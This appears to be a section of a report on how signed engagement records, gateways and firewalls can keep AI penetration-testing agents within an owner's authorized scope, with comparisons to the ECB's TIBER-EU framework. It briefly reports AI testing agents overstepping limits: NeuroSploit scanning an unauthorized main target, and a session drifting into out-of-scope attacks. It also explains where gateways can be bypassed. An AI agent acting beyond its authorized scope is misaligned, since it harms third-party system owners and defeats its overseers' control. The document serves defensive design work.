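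A gateway doesn't depend on the model's judgment. David and colleagues proved that if every action passes through a correctly built gateway, the actions it allows will satisfy the written terms, even if an attacker has taken over the model. They checked the core of the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical arguments.

The proof doesn't apply to an agent that can bypass the gateway. The gateway must also be able to read requests before encryption, because an encrypted connection shows which server the agent is contacting but not whether the agent is reading a page or submitting a form. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover what a permitted request contains, such as a database command that deletes the shop's orders. The proved version also leaves out dates, which nearly every real engagement has.

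Ordinary programming mistakes are another risk. Dos Santos tested NeuroSploit, an open-source testing agent that he develops, and found that it rejected permissions that had been altered or signed with the wrong key. It also removed an unauthorized machine from its list of targets. But when the unauthorized machine was the main target of the run, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed, because it never compared the main target with the permission. Dos Santos also reviewed four other systems that perform or evaluate automated testing, and found no claim in their published material that they enforced a signed scope.

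Network limits are simpler, so they are harder to get wrong. But a firewall can't distinguish harmless requests from destructive ones. Many websites also share addresses through the same hosting company, so a firewall that lets the agent reach the shop may let it reach other people's sites.

| Method | What it can control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Anything people can describe in words | The model may ignore or reinterpret them |
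| Gateway | Targets, techniques, dates and number of requests | It covers only traffic that it receives and can read |
| Network limits | Addresses and types of connection | They are too coarse to control techniques |

The firewall, the gateway and the model work best together. The firewall can force all the agent's traffic through the gateway, which enforces the terms of the engagement record, and the model can judge what is sensible within those terms.

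### What exists and what is proposed

Digital signatures, OAuth and firewalls are in everyday use. Verifiable Credentials and Rich Authorization Requests are published standards, though neither is specific to security testing. AWS Security Agent enforces a list of permitted targets at the network level, but that list comes from the customer's settings and domain checks, not from a record the owner signed.

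NeuroSploit and ROE Gate are working software, but the evidence about how well they enforce a scope comes mainly from their own developers. NeuroSploit's permissions also rely on a shared secret, so a firm that holds the secret could forge a permission from the client. Dos Santos recommends switching to digital signatures made with a private key that only the client holds.

South and colleagues' delegation token, David and colleagues' contracts, and *Mandato* (2026) are all research proposals. *Mandato* would have people sign mandates for AI agents, and the protocol that carries the agents' requests would enforce them. Payments are further along. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for agents that buy things already expresses the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the details of the transaction.

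### How Europe supervises tests of its banks

European banks already use a version of this idea in which people do most of the checking. In 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a framework for red team tests on live financial systems. EU law now requires certain large banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the ECB oversees them.

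A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the bank's defenders. Outside specialists research the likely attackers, and outside testers then imitate them. The authority appoints a test manager, who follows the test closely but doesn't run it.

The control team writes a scope document listing the bank's critical functions, usually no more than ten, the systems behind them, and what the testers should try to achieve on each. The bank's management body and the test manager both approve the document. Contracts forbid the testers to bribe or blackmail employees, or to add systems to the scope without authorization. If the test departs from the agreed scope and the bank and the test manager can't agree on what to do, both can take the matter to their superiors, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

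The control team can halt a test if it fears damage, but in the mandatory tests of large banks it needs the test manager's agreement to order a pause. At the end, the authority issues an attestation if the test followed the rules. Authorities in other countries can accept this attestation instead of ordering their own test.

A process like this would probably have prevented the dispute in Iowa, because senior officials and an outside authority would have reviewed the list of buildings beforehand. Other owners' consent would still be needed. The ECB recommends that banks make sure their contracts with technology suppliers allow testing on the suppliers' systems.

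This process would be far too slow for most tests by AI agents, because preparation alone can take six months, while an agent may finish its attack in a day. A bank's scope would also be hard to turn into a short list of addresses, because the testers may use any part of the bank's infrastructure to reach the critical systems. A gateway would have to let the agent move through all of that infrastructure and still identify every system that belonged to someone else.

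### Who vouches for the signer

A signature from the retailer's head of security is useful only if that person is authorized to approve tests. *Provable Authority* proposes that each organization keep one up-to-date record of which employees and AI agents may approve what, and that software check it whenever someone relies on an approval. The retailer's record could let its head of security approve tests of the shop but not of the payroll system. *Mandato* would add support from qualified trust services, the companies that EU law recognizes for tasks such as issuing signatures with legal force.

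Both ideas would help confirm that the retailer had agreed, but they wouldn't have settled the argument over the courthouse in Adel. A gateway could require signatures from both the courts and the county, but only if someone had realized that both had a claim to the building. Someone with knowledge of property and contracts has to work that out before a signed file can record it.

A domain check can fill part of the gap for websites. If the gateway accepted only a public key that the owner had published on the target's domain, a stranger couldn't sign a valid record for that target. The check would still have the weaknesses described earlier. For example, a server under the client's name may belong to a supplier.

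### What the AI developer would learn

Testing firms promise their clients secrecy, and many would hesitate to send an AI developer a file that names a client and the week when its security alarms might come from a test. TIBER-EU addresses a similar worry by giving each test a code name, which everyone uses instead of the bank's name.

Selective disclosure could hide the contacts, the other targets and most of the terms. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) goes further with a small working example based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A firm might use such a proof to show that a valid record covers its next action without revealing the record. Hashing the target's name would not reliably hide it, because anyone could hash a list of well-known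 domains and look for a match.

These methods can't hide much from a developer that hosts the model. The model has to read the client's web pages to attack them, so the developer's computers receive the client's name anyway. Hiding the record is more useful when a different company checks it, or when the developer deletes conversations but would have to keep authorization records.

The developer could also have the gateway check the record and return a signed yes or no. The developer would then learn very little, but the answer would be only as reliable as whoever ran the gateway. If the testing firm ran it, a dishonest firm could sign any answer, and the developer would again be relying on a customer's word.

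### Changes during a test

Testers often find systems that nobody mentioned in the contract. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) suggests having a small model estimate whether each new system falls within the signed scope, and asking a person when the estimate is close to even. In its example, the scope covers every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent finds internal-staging.example.com. The model might estimate a 55% chance that this system is in scope, so a person should decide.

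In the *Beyond Automation* session, the tester chose from a list of options, and that choice led to an attack outside the scope. Under a signed record, the firm could narrow the scope on its own, as with a macaroon, but only the owner could widen it, by signing a new record. The owner would need someone on call to sign, or the agent might sit idle all weekend.

People who receive too many questions start to approve them without reading. Clearer records would reduce the number of questions but not eliminate them. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five professional testers judged thousands of actions by agents, and in about 12% of cases they didn't all agree on whether the action was in scope.

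### Tasks without a target

A request for a mail server exploit names no target, so no owner could sign an engagement record. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which servers an agent may reach, from limits on tasks, such as what work it may do. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them precisely. An exploit request needs a task limit, which is much vaguer.

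A client could sign a record permitting a testing firm to develop an exploit for the client's mail server. The record would be some evidence of a legitimate purpose, but like proof of control, it wouldn't limit where the firm used the exploit.

The developer could keep the code in a hosted system and let the agent run it only through the gateway. The firm would receive a report showing that the attack had worked. Many clients would accept this, but some want the exploit itself to confirm that their repair works. A record can also name who may receive the results, as the retailer's does. David and colleagues' gateway can enforce this rule for transfers that the software labels correctly, but it doesn't inspect messages for hidden code. Checking the customer's identity remains the more useful safeguard for this kind of work.

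### Who would run a registry

A central registry of engagement records would make checking easy, since every AI developer could consult the same list. It would also be a valuable target for thieves, who would learn which companies were about to be tested and when their staff might dismiss a real attack as part of the test. A government that ran the registry would learn the same about foreign companies, and an AI developer that ran it would learn about its competitors' customers.

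Bug bounties don't have this problem because their terms are already public. Owners can use security.txt, a standard file on their websites, to tell researchers where to report flaws and find the policy, but the standard has no machine-readable way to describe a scope. *Machine-Readable CVD Policies* (Behring and Berg, 2026) proposes a format that would include the scope and the conditions for testing. An agent could then check a target against the owner's published terms without interpreting legal prose. The proposal is an early draft that expires in March 2027 unless it is renewed.

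Private tests may not need a registry either. The owner could give the signed record directly to the testing firm and the gateway, and publish only its own public key and a list of canceled record numbers. If those numbers were random, an outsider would learn that the owner had canceled some permissions, but not which firm it had hired or what the firm was testing.
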